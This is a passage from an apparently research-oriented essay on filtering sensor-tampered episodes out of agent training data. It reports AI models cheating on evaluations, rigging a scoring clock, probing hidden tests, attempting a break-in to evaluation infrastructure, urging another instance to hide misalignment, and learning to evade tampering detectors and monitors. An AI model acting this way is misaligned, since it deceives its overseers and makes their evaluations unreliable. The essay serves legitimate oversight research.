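This works only to the extent that tampered episodes look doubtful. Suppose a pool of 10,000 good-looking episodes contains 500 fake positives. In 400 of them the agent used tricks that an auditor notices 90% of the time, and in the other 100 it used a trick that no auditor ever notices. The overseer audits the whole pool and removes what the auditors find, then does so again until they find nothing:

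| Audit | Fake positives found | Fake positives left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 360 | 140 |
| Second | 36 | 104 |
| Third | 4 | 100 |
| Fourth | 0 | 100 |

Someone who saw discoveries fall to zero might conclude that the pool is clean, although about 1% of it is still fake. Removing the recognisable tampering has also lowered *d* from 0.72 for the original fake positives to zero for those that remain. An overseer who still used 0.72 in the formula after the fourth audit would get a bound of about 0.04%, far below the true rate.

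Roger and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering. In their setting, a detection technique scores how suspicious each episode is while an agent is being trained, and they think it plausible that removing a fixed percentage of the most suspicious episodes is enough in practice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) similarly use a model's internal features to pick out training episodes for investigation or removal. But Roger and colleagues did not test their techniques against agents under pressure to evade them. If the filter also decides which episodes earn reward, training reinforces the tampering that the filter misses, so *d* may fall during training.

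Strict filtering can also remove the episodes that the overseer needs most. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup, and the estimate depended heavily on what it did with those runs:

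| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. An overseer who discards doubtful runs to build a clean dataset could also lose the data on long tasks, and would then have few examples of a capable agent succeeding at something difficult.

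METR's category of cheating is wider than sensor tampering. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and an answer obtained that way may well be correct. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The first two estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since both count a passing run as a success if METR missed the cheating in it.

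### AI systems as auditors

A long agent run can take a person hours to read, but an AI system can read it in minutes, which makes it practical to check every episode instead of a sample. The AI auditor might also notice things that a person would overlook, which would raise *d*.

The most detailed public test of this is MALT, a dataset that METR released in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, covering 403 tasks and 21 models. METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. They found a behaviour of interest in 1,676 and judged the other 1,014 benign. Nobody reviewed the remaining 8,229, which METR presumes to be benign. Based on the reviewed transcripts, METR expects about 6% of the unreviewed ones, or roughly 490, to be mislabelled.

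METR prompted most of the bad behaviour in MALT. In 1,505 runs, it prompted a model to sandbag (underperform on purpose) or do something similar. Only 103 runs are unprompted examples of what METR calls generalised reward hacking, where an agent bypasses or ignores the constraints of its task. These 103 are more relevant to someone building a clean set, because a sandbagging agent usually produces bad readings, so its runs would be left out anyway.

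METR then had language models, which it calls monitors, score each transcript for suspicion from 0 to 10. The best monitor for reward hacking gave a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one 96% of the time. METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on about 5% of benign runs. At that false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

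These figures allow a rough estimate of how well such a monitor would clean a dataset. In the Qwen Team's data, nearly 6% of an agent's passing runs involved tampering with the test harness. If 60 of 1,000 passing runs are fake positives and the monitor performs as it did on MALT, it flags about 52 of the fake positives and 47 of the good runs. Discarding everything flagged leaves 901 runs, about 8 of them fake positives, so the contamination rate falls from 6% to about 0.9%. That is a large improvement for little effort, but the set still contains some tampering.

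A monitor might not do as well on other data. METR found the 103 examples by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. A person then confirmed each one. This process would probably miss an agent that tampered without getting an unusual score or using any of those words. So the 87% is the monitors' success rate on tampering that METR could find by other means, and it has the same limitation as a rate based on planted examples. METR says that strong results on MALT are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

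Monitors also missed some flagrant cases. One agent was asked to make a piece of code run faster. It replaced the clock function that the scoring script used, so that the measured time was a thousand times too short, and described this in a comment as a trick affecting the time reported to the scorer. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers. METR thinks that better prompts and more capable models would fix many such failures. The monitors it tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better on the same transcripts, but the agents they would have to check have also become more capable.

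A more capable auditor brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Roger and colleagues note that asking a language model for the true outcome would work on some of their datasets. They expect this to become unreliable once models can extract more from an episode than people can, because a model trained on human-written text is likely to behave like the human simulator and pass the episodes that fool people.

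The auditor might also collude with the agent. The incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. An overseer can reduce this risk by choosing a weaker or unrelated model as auditor, but *d* will be lower if the weaker model understands less of what the agent did.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

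Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor can search this text for signs that the agent intended to tamper. If an agent wrote that it couldn't fix the bug and would make the tests pass some other way, the auditor has a reason to discard the run even if the code looks fine. An auditor can't determine intent from outcomes alone, so this text is one of the few sources of evidence for it.

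In METR's experiments with MALT, hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking but made them clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. METR suggests this is because an attempted reward hack has to appear in the agent's code, where a monitor can find it, while sandbagging often leaves no trace outside the reasoning. The evidence on reward hacking is weak, because few of the reward hacking runs included visible reasoning.

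The sandbagging result has a different weakness. METR had told the model to sandbag, and the model often mentioned this instruction in its reasoning, so METR had a second model remove those mentions. The remaining reasoning was often still quite open about the plan, and an agent that sandbagged without being told to might have written something less obvious.

Reasoning that points to tampering is good grounds for discarding an episode, but the absence of such reasoning is a much weaker basis for keeping one. An agent may tamper out of a habit that training reinforced, without writing anything about it. If developers penalise a model for writing about tampering, it may learn to keep tampering without mentioning it in its reasoning.

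According to METR, OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, in order to reduce that pressure. The model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about METR's test environment.

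METR believes that a conventional pre-release test can't show whether a model has learned to behave better or only to hide its misbehaviour better, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. An overseer who receives a finished dataset from someone else is in an even worse position. The transcripts may contain pages of innocent reasoning, but the overseer can't tell how far to trust it without a record of how the developer trained the agent.

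## Choosing episodes by who produced them

An overseer who knows how an agent was produced can argue that its episodes are clean without inspecting each one. If the agent would not or could not have tampered, its good sensor readings came from good outcomes. This avoids the circularity of inspection, because nobody has to recognise a tampered episode. Instead, the overseer has to show that the agent would not or could not have tampered in any episode in the set.

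Tampering is less likely if the agent that produced an episode can't find a way to fool the sensors, or can't carry it out. It is also less likely if the agent doesn't choose its actions for their effect on the sensors. Neither fact is enough to rule tampering out. An agent that isn't trying to affect the sensors can still knock over a camera and leave it pointing at a photograph of the diamond. An agent that can't tamper in one task may be able to in another, where the sensors are within reach. A robber could also doctor the camera, so the overseer has to know that nobody else interfered.

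### Random actions

The simplest source of episodes is an agent that acts at random, such as the untrained system that Xu suggested starting with. An agent without a plan can fool the sensors only by luck. Christiano writes in his Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms that he thinks it is hard to make sensors that a powerful AI cannot tamper with, but much easier to make ones that random actions cannot tamper with.

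Luck still matters, because the overseer keeps only the episodes with good readings. Suppose that a random agent truly succeeds with probability *s* and tampers successfully with probability *t*. The contamination rate among the good-looking episodes is then

*t* / (*s* + *t*)

The table shows what happens if *t* is one in a million.

| Chance of real success (*s*) | Contamination rate | Runs needed for 1,000 good-looking episodes |
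|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.9 million |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 500 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 990 million |

The agent is equally likely to tamper in every row, so contamination rises only because the task gets harder. Showing that a random agent produces clean episodes on an easy task is therefore very little evidence that it will do so on a hard one. To keep contamination below 0.1%, *t* has to be less than about a thousandth of *s*, so this source suits tasks that an agent can sometimes complete by chance.

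Christiano gives a mathematical example with the same structure. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a smaller number *a* and seeing whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of *a*. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and seven Carmichael numbers, so more than 99% of the numbers that always pass are prime. But only three of the numbers that always pass end in 5, and two of those, 1105 and 2465, are composite. Christiano argues that the test can mislead anyone who searches for a prime with some further property, if that property is rare among primes and common among composites.

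### Weak agents

A weak agent with some training succeeds more often than a random one, which raises *s*. The argument still assumes that the agent is not clever enough to work out how to fool the sensors. However, the training that raises *s* may also raise *t*, and the contamination rate depends on the ratio between them.

A model's general capability is also a poor guide to whether it will try to cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack into simulated computer systems while staying within set rules. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a language model to look for runs that broke those rules. Every model it checked attempted to cheat some of the time, and the more capable models did not cheat clearly more or less often than the others. AISI thinks the rate depends substantially on how developers trained each model.

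Many of these attempts failed, and some common ones, such as searching the internet for a solution, did not involve a sensor. The models were also all fairly capable, so the result leaves open whether a much weaker model would be safe. But the result gives an overseer no reason to expect clean episodes from the weakest of several current models.

The same model can also behave very differently on different sets of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, on another. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on the second collection because it could see the whole scoring function, the tasks were harder, or the software around the model was different. A visible scoring function would raise *t* and harder tasks would lower *s*,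 and either change increases the share of tampered episodes in the set.

An overseer who relies on an agent being unable to tamper therefore has to argue for this task by task, and the argument has to cover everything the agent can reach, including other agents. Evaluations in 2026 sometimes assumed that agents were isolated when they were not. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes coordinated to trick a scorer.

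The extreme case is a task that nobody can complete, so *s* is zero and every good-looking episode is fake. AISI created one by accident when it misconfigured a test. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system. An overseer who didn't know the task was impossible could have mistaken a pass for an impressive success. Having a person complete each task first would rule out impossible tasks, but this only works for tasks that people can complete.

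### Human demonstrators

People can tamper with sensors, so the case for using human demonstrations depends on the demonstrators not intending to. Some evidence for this comes from METR, which paid people to do the same kinds of task it gives to models and offered them more money for better scores. It knows of only one instance in which a person cheated in the way that models do.

METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as not starting their clock on time, and that it saw this on rare occasions. It thinks people might have behaved more like the models if the cleverer tricks had been the only ones available. If speed is one of the readings an overseer uses, starting the clock late makes a slow run look fast. METR's count also covers only the instances it is aware of, so it may have missed some, as may a check that finds no tampering in a sample.

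A bonus for high scores gives people a reason to tamper with the sensors, much as reward training does for a model. An overseer who pays for demonstrations to build a clean dataset could pay by the hour instead. Some people might then try less hard, which would lower *s*, but everyone would have much less to gain from faking a success.

### Models that imitate people

Human demonstrations are expensive, and a model that imitates people can supply episodes more cheaply. Roger and colleagues argue for using such a model before reward training, while people still understand its behaviour. Their argument relies partly on people inspecting that behaviour, so it would fail for any behaviour that people don't understand.

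A better argument is that imitation training makes the model more likely to take the actions the demonstrator took. The sensor readings don't affect how the model is adjusted, so training reinforces tampering only if a demonstrator tampered.

A model that faithfully imitates people will tamper about as often as they do, even if that is only one run in a thousand. The argument fails altogether if the "demonstrations" include runs by an agent that had reward training, because the imitator will copy that agent's tampering. It is also weaker for language models, because they first learn from a vast amount of other text, some of which describes how people have gamed tests. An overseer therefore needs to know everything the model was trained on.

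The benchmark by Roger and colleagues does not test any of this, because they built their trusted sets to be clean. For the vault dataset, they wrote 29 easy action templates, none of which leads to tampering, and 76 hard ones. They generated the trusted episodes from the easy templates alone. For the dataset of short programs, they limited the trusted set to functions of four lines or fewer and removed any that were wrong but passed some of the tests. They could remove these only because they knew which functions were wrong.

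Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ran the closest thing to a test in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The world stored the agent's numerical feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushed a block changed the feedback it learned from. They counted an episode as tampered if the feedback was ever off by more than 10, when a small apple was worth 1 and a large one 10.

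| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| From rewards shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| From the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| By imitating a demonstrator | 8% | 14.0 |

The imitator tampered about as rarely as the agent that learned from the true rewards, which supports the idea that imitation creates no pressure to tamper. (Its training signal did not pass through the blocks. When it did, imitation went much worse, which the researchers mostly put down to how they had built the blocks.)

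But 8% is a lot for a clean set. The agent that learned from the true rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, but 6% of its episodes counted as tampered, presumably because it bumped into the blocks on its way to the apples. Not all of those episodes would be fake positives, since a bump can lower the feedback as well as raise it, but they would still fail the stricter standard, under which each sensor must be able to show a failure. An agent that doesn't aim to tamper produces a clean set only if the sensors are also hard to disturb by accident.

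### What reward training does to the odds

It matters a great deal whether the episodes come from before or after reward training. Developers often train with a penalty for moving away from the original policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions beforehand. They look for a new policy that maximises

average reward − *β* × (distance from the original policy)

where *β* sets the weight of the penalty. If they measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the best policy has a simple form. It gives each course of action a probability proportional to

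original probability × e^(reward/*β*)

Now compare an honest approach with a tampering one. Suppose the honest approach passes the tests 80% of the time, for reasons outside the agent's control, and the tampering approach passes 90% of the time. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, tampering has an average advantage (Δ) of 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of tampering over honest work by e^(Δ/*β*). If the original policy tampered once for every 10,000 times it worked honestly, the result depends on *β* as follows:

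| Penalty weight (*β*) | Factor | Odds of tampering after training | Share of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 to 3,700 | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.005 | 485 million | 48,500 to 1 | Over 99.99% |

So a policy that started out almost entirely honest can end up tampering most of the time because tampering works slightly better. The change is abrupt, since halving *β* from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the share of tampering from 1.5% to 69%.

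The formula describes the end result of ideal training. Real training stops earlier, and it can't reinforce a trick that the agent never finds. If tampering has no advantage, the formula implies that reward training leaves the ratio of fake to real successes unchanged. That is probably too optimistic, because the formula treats each course of action separately. A trick that makes any set of tests pass earns reward on every task, while a repair to one program mostly teaches the agent about that kind of bug, so the trick may spread faster.

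Selecting runs by score has a similar effect without any training. An overseer who draws many runs from an honest imitator and keeps the highest-scoring ones favours whatever produces high scores, including any sensor tampering, even if the imitator never aimed at the sensors.

An agent punished for tampering during training may still be a poor source of episodes, because it can learn to tamper without being detected. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of tampering, and it missed no tampered episodes when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. They then used it to penalise a new agent and end any episode in which it was fairly sure of tampering. The new agent took longer to learn to tamper, but eventually did so in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without the detector. It had learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little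 at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, so the detector now missed more than half of the tampered episodes.

Instructions may not remove the aim either. In one of METR's tasks where o3 often cheated, METR added an instruction to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still cheated in most runs. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but an overseer would need evidence that the particular agent does.

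### Training without a reward for tampering

Some designs are meant to let an agent learn from feedback without giving it a reason to tamper with that feedback. If one of them worked, an overseer could use episodes from reward-trained agents and still argue that those agents did not aim to tamper, so the overseer would not be limited to what people can demonstrate.

Uesato and colleagues propose a design called decoupled approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out the first, and asks a supervisor how good the second would be. Training uses the supervisor's answer to make the second action more or less likely. If the first action is tampering, it distorts the feedback about the second, which was drawn independently, so the tampering doesn't reinforce itself.

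For example, an agent might be equally likely to work or tamper. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next.

| | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's approval | 1 | 0 |
| Average feedback in ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Average feedback with decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |
| The same, if tampering raises only feedback about tampering | 1 | 5 |

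In ordinary training, tampering looks far better than working. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so the feedback for both actions rises by 5 on average and working stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to all feedback.

The last row breaks that assumption. The tampering raises only the feedback about tampering itself, and the agent again favors tampering. An agent might do this by persuading the supervisor that some forms of tampering are good. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and say their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely chooses these actions, but they have not proved it.

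In the apple-collecting world, agents trained with two versions of decoupled approval tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes. The agent that learned from the true rewards also tampered in 6%. Agents that received approval for the actions they actually took tampered in 18% and 26%, so much of the improvement over 78% came from using approval, whether decoupled or not. Approval already takes an action's later consequences into account, so these agents needed to optimise only one step at a time. They tampered when they came across the blocks on their way, but did not go looking for them.

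The main difficulty for an overseer is getting accurate approval. Uesato and colleagues computed approval with a network that had learned from the true rewards, and they assume throughout that approval is accurate. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, without seeing their results. Unlike a detector, the supervisor need not recognise every way of distorting the feedback. But if an action would fool the cameras and the supervisor thinks it would protect the diamond, the supervisor will approve of it, and training will reinforce it.

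An older design separates feedback from influence in another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for correct predictions has a reason to give self-fulfilling answers. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually, the operators shut it down with zero reward and then read the answer. In occasional "erasure events", nobody sees the answer, and an automated system scores the prediction once the outcome is known.

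If *F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward could be −(*F* − *o*)² after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is 0 whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

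Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded on the public outcome would do best to predict 10.5, because the profit would then also be 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody read the answer but not when people did, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read its predictions.

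An inflated profit of 10.5 is a real profit, so this is not sensor tampering. But the design would also remove the reward for an answer that got someone to falsify the accounts. Nobody reads the answer in the erased episodes, so it can't affect the accounts through a reader. An overseer could therefore collect those episodes with some confidence that the oracle did not arrange the readings.

That confidence depends on two conditions. First, the oracle must be unable to manipulate the automated scoring system, which is itself a sensor. Second, the operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle's best prediction would depend on what people do after reading the second oracle's answer.

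Erased episodes are also scarce. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 erased episodes takes about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. No real answers are erased, so no questions are wasted, but the overseer has no erased episodes to collect.

The greater limitation is that a counterfactual oracle makes forecasts, while the vault's owner wants episodes in which an agent protected the diamond. Erasing a forecast leaves the world as it would have been without it, but if the agent's actions are erased, the diamond is left unprotected and there is no success to record.

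### Tampering that requires trying

Christiano's proposal combines the two grounds for trusting a source. He puts it forward in his Alignment Research Center post as something to fall back on if it turns out to be impossible to tell from a predictor's workings why the sensors will show success. The predictor would then be like the Fermat test, which gives the same result for primes and Carmichael numbers. In outline the proposal is to

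1. harden the sensors until nobody can tamper with them "accidentally", and
2. show that whatever proposes the actions can distinguish deliberate tampering from doing the task as intended, even if the predictor cannot.

Hardening the sensors would deal with accidents like the bumped blocks. The sensors must withstand more than random actions, because an agent that proposes coherent plans is more likely to succeed at tampering as well as at the task. Christiano hopes that sensors can be made hard enough that even a generally competent agent will not fool them unless it is specifically trying to. In the earlier formula, hardening would keep *t* very small for every agent that is not trying to tamper, including agents skilled enough to have a high *s*. If this worked, an overseer who knew that an agent was not trying to tamper could trust its episodes without assuming that it was weak.

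The second step would tell the overseer which agents are trying, and Christiano sees it as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast good readings without representing whether they are real, an agent might also find plans that produce good readings without representing whether they are real, much as someone could try numbers until one passes the Fermat test and never learn whether it is prime. Christiano does not think this follows automatically. He points out that the prime number example is hard to adapt to a system that proposes actions, which might mean that proposing differs from predicting in a way that helps.

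Current models give mixed evidence on how easily an observer can tell what a model is trying to do. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. In AISI's later tests, models often cheated without any written reasoning about it, and when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. An overseer therefore can't carry out the second step just by asking the model. These results don't refute Christiano's proposal, which concerns the computation that produces the actions rather than what a model writes about them.

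Christiano also raises an objection to the first step. However hard the sensors are to tamper with, an agent can always defeat them with one fairly simple action: building another agent to do the tampering. An agent that proposes actions without any particular aim will sometimes propose this one, so hardening the sensors cannot reduce the chance of accidental tampering below a certain level.

The floor matters more on tasks where genuine success is rare. Suppose an agent that is not trying to tamper sets off such a helper once in ten million runs. If the agent genuinely succeeds in one run in a hundred, the helper adds 0.001% to the contamination rate. If it genuinely succeeds in one run in ten million, half of the episodes that look successful are fake.

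Christiano replies that the helper must also act deliberately to tamper, so if deliberate tampering is detectable in general, it is detectable in the helper too. He finds it plausible that the proposal works with helpers if and only if it works without them, and he would rather solve the simpler case without helpers first than abandon the proposal because of them. He accepts that someone will have to deal with helpers eventually.

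This is a reasonable way to set research priorities, but it is less useful to someone assembling a dataset now, because the record of an episode may include the command that started the helper and nothing about how the helper worked. Elsewhere in the post, Christiano suggests supervising an agent's actions closely for signs that it is delegating the tampering. The overseer could go further and exclude every episode in which the agent started another program, hired someone or sent instructions to another system. That rule might leave enough episodes for the vault, but it would leave hardly any for a coding agent, which starts other programs in almost every run.

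## Making sensors harder to fool

An overseer who is still collecting episodes can first improve the sensors, for example by adding a second camera. Better sensors make tampering less likely to succeed, whoever produces the episodes, but they have to be in place before the agent acts.

### More sensors

Suppose the diamond is gone, and each sensor has a small probability *q* of showing it anyway because of a fault. If *k* sensors fail independently, the probability that all of them are wrong together is

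*qᵏ*

An agent that aims at every sensor removes the independence, because a single decision to tamper lies behind all *k* errors. If the agent makes an attempt with probability *a*, and each sensor then falls to it with probability *p*, the probability that all of them are wrong is

*a* · *pᵏ*

The table compares the two when *q* is 0.1%, *a* is 1% and *p* is 90%.

| Sensors (*k*) | All wrong by accident | All wrong because of the agent |
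|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.81% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.73% |
| 5 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.59% |

Going from one sensor to five makes accidents a trillion times rarer but prevents only about a third of successful tampering. Even that reduction in tampering assumes each sensor needs a different trick. If one trick works on five identical cameras, the last column stays at 0.90%.

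The recent overview from the Alignment Research Center makes a similar distinction between nature and trained models. It accepts learning about natural data from samples because nothing has optimised nature to fool anyone, whereas training has optimised a model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

Sensors of different kinds are harder to fool than copies of one kind. In a toy problem from an Alignment Research Center post by Christiano, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate reports the weight on it. To hide the theft of the diamond, the robot has to put diamond-coloured objects in front of both cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate.

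Extra sensors also expose failed tampering attempts. Roger and colleagues point out that if an AI system hacks one camera but not the other, the footage will be blatantly inconsistent. In the last row of the table, about 41% of attempts fool some of the five sensors but not all. For every two botched attempts the overseer sees, about three others fool all five sensors and look like real successes. A few contradictory episodes are therefore a reason to distrust the agent's other episodes too.

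This warning may fade as the agent improves. Roger and colleagues note that reward gives an agent an incentive to leave no evidence of tampering. Such an agent might produce many real successes, many complete fakes, and few cases in between.

Industrial plants also face deliberate sensor manipulation. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) note in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that machine-learning detectors can raise an alarm without identifying which sensor the attacker manipulated. This makes the problem hard for plant operators to diagnose, but someone building a clean dataset can discard the episode without knowing which sensor was wrong.

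Roger and colleagues would like overseers to have redundant measurements of every consequence that matters for judging an action. They accept that some things are hard or expensive to measure redundantly, and that overseers can consider only short-term consequences, probably those that appear within a week. A dataset built on such measurements would leave out tasks whose results take longer to appear.

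### Secret sensors

An agent may find it harder to fool a sensor it doesn't know about. The overseer could hide a second camera, choose its position at random for each episode, or make surprise inspections of the vault. If developers also keep the hidden camera's readings out of the reward, training doesn't favour actions that fool that camera.

That protection gradually disappears if the hidden camera's readings are used to select which episodes the agent learns from. Training then reinforces any tampering that fools the hidden camera, even if the agent never represents that the camera exists.

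Keeping sensors secret does little against tampering that would work on any camera, such as a convincing fake diamond. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives another reason not to rely on secrecy. A model can predict what each possible sensor would show and how a person would interpret the readings, so it doesn't need information about exactly which ones exist. Predicting all the sensors need not be much more complex than predicting one. An agent with such a model could look for plans that would produce acceptable readings on any sensor the overseer might have hidden.

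ARC also considers using hypothetical sensors. The overseer varies the real sensors at random and trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People can then examine predictions for many hypothetical sensors, which gives them a better chance of noticing tampering. For example, the overseer might ask what a camera behind the pedestal would have shown in a past episode. But these predictions may not be reasonable, since the training data come only from real sensors.

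### Protecting the sensors and their records

Locks and guards can keep an agent away from a camera. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to run the tests from an original copy on a machine the agent can't change. The agent then can't rewrite the tests, but it can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

Cryptography can protect data on its way from the sensor to the archive. A camera can sign each frame with a secret key, so that altering the recording later without the key makes the signature invalid. But the signature shows only that the frame came from that camera. If someone hangs a picture in front of the lens, the camera will sign the frames showing that picture too.

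A more ambitious design puts a tiny light-powered chip with a secret key inside the diamond. A laser sends the chip a stream of new challenges, and a high-speed camera records its answers, which prove that it has the key without revealing it. If the camera records 1,000 frames per second, a robber would have about a millisecond to extract the key or divert the signals to swap the diamond unnoticed. This might be extremely hard even for a very capable attacker.

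However, the answers prove only that the chip is still responding, so the owner has to trust that nobody can separate it from the stone. The chip could erase its key when someone interferes with it, but it would need another sensor to detect the interference, and a robber could try to fool that sensor. It is also unclear what could serve the chip's purpose when the desired outcome is a correct program or a person's safety.

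### Attacks by the overseer's own team

The overseer's team can try to fool the sensors before any agent does and fix the weaknesses it finds. In his Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano suggests combining such attacks with research into the principles by which sensors can fail. Principles are more useful than a list of tricks because they can also help the team guard against tricks it hasn't thought of. For example, once the team understands that a good enough image of an object looks the same on camera as the object itself, the owner can guard the whole space between the pedestal and the lens.

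Sandia National Laboratories' *AI Cyber Threat Hunting* (2026) describes an exercise of this kind, using sensor data from an industrial process and eight detectors that learn what is normal from 134 days of readings. The researchers work out what each detector's score assumes, attack that assumption with manipulated readings that stay within physical limits, and measure what the detector misses. The exercise can expose weak detectors, but it doesn't establish that the 134 days of readings were free of tampering, because it treats them as normal.

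A human team will miss tricks that a capable agent might find. Christiano thinks AI systems could help build sensors and look for their weaknesses, though he acknowledges that such helpers may be hard to train. People defending the sensors would then not have to match the most capable systems by themselves. They would have help from all AI systems except those that plan with predictors nobody can interpret.

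### An inquiry afterwards

Christiano's case for this approach is that the overseer only needs to look back over the recorded actions and observations, with AI systems arguing over them, and decide whether tampering might have produced them. This doesn't require a sensor that reliably reveals every disaster. The overseer can apply a very conservative standard and search the record for "anything avoidably funny". Christiano adds that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace.

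Someone building a clean set can afford that standard, but it catches only tampering that leaves something suspicious in the record.

One of Christiano's two worries about relying on hardened sensors is that it is not settled what finally counts as a reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, an AI system that seized control could rewrite the dataset and make the "readings" perfect, however well people had protected the cameras. He expects deeper ambiguities in practice.

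If a training dataset contains no tampering, the stored file matches what the camera recorded in every episode, so a predictor trained on it could have learned to forecast either one. The two differ only in a new situation where someone changes the file.

His second worry is that safety would depend on the defenders staying ahead. He finds it frightening to imagine a world where the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power stops them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. He calls this a vague unease that careful study of the actual risks might remove. Earlier in the post, he warns that developers who keep improving their measurements may get systems that work well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically.

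Even if defenders improve sensors faster than agents learn to fool them, a tamper-free dataset collected with very good sensors is poor evidence about the agent's aims, as it was for the agent that built walls because they were easy to build.

### Leaving out part of a plan

David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center, has described a test that relies on tampering being fragile. The overseer removes some of the agent's actions from a plan and asks the predictor what the sensors would show. The predicted readings should be bad but consistent if the plan was real protection, and inconsistent if it was tampering. Roger and colleagues describe the same difference for poorly executed plans, but are not sure how to exploit it.

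Take a vault with two cameras, A and B, and a robber on the way. One plan protects the diamond by locking the door and barring the window, and both steps are necessary. The other lets the robber take it and doctors the two cameras. Each plan has two actions, so there are four subsets to check:

| Actions kept | Protective plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A and B show a diamond | A and B show a diamond |
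| First only | A and B show an empty pedestal | A shows a diamond, B an empty pedestal |
| Second only | A and B show an empty pedestal | A shows an empty pedestal, B a diamond |
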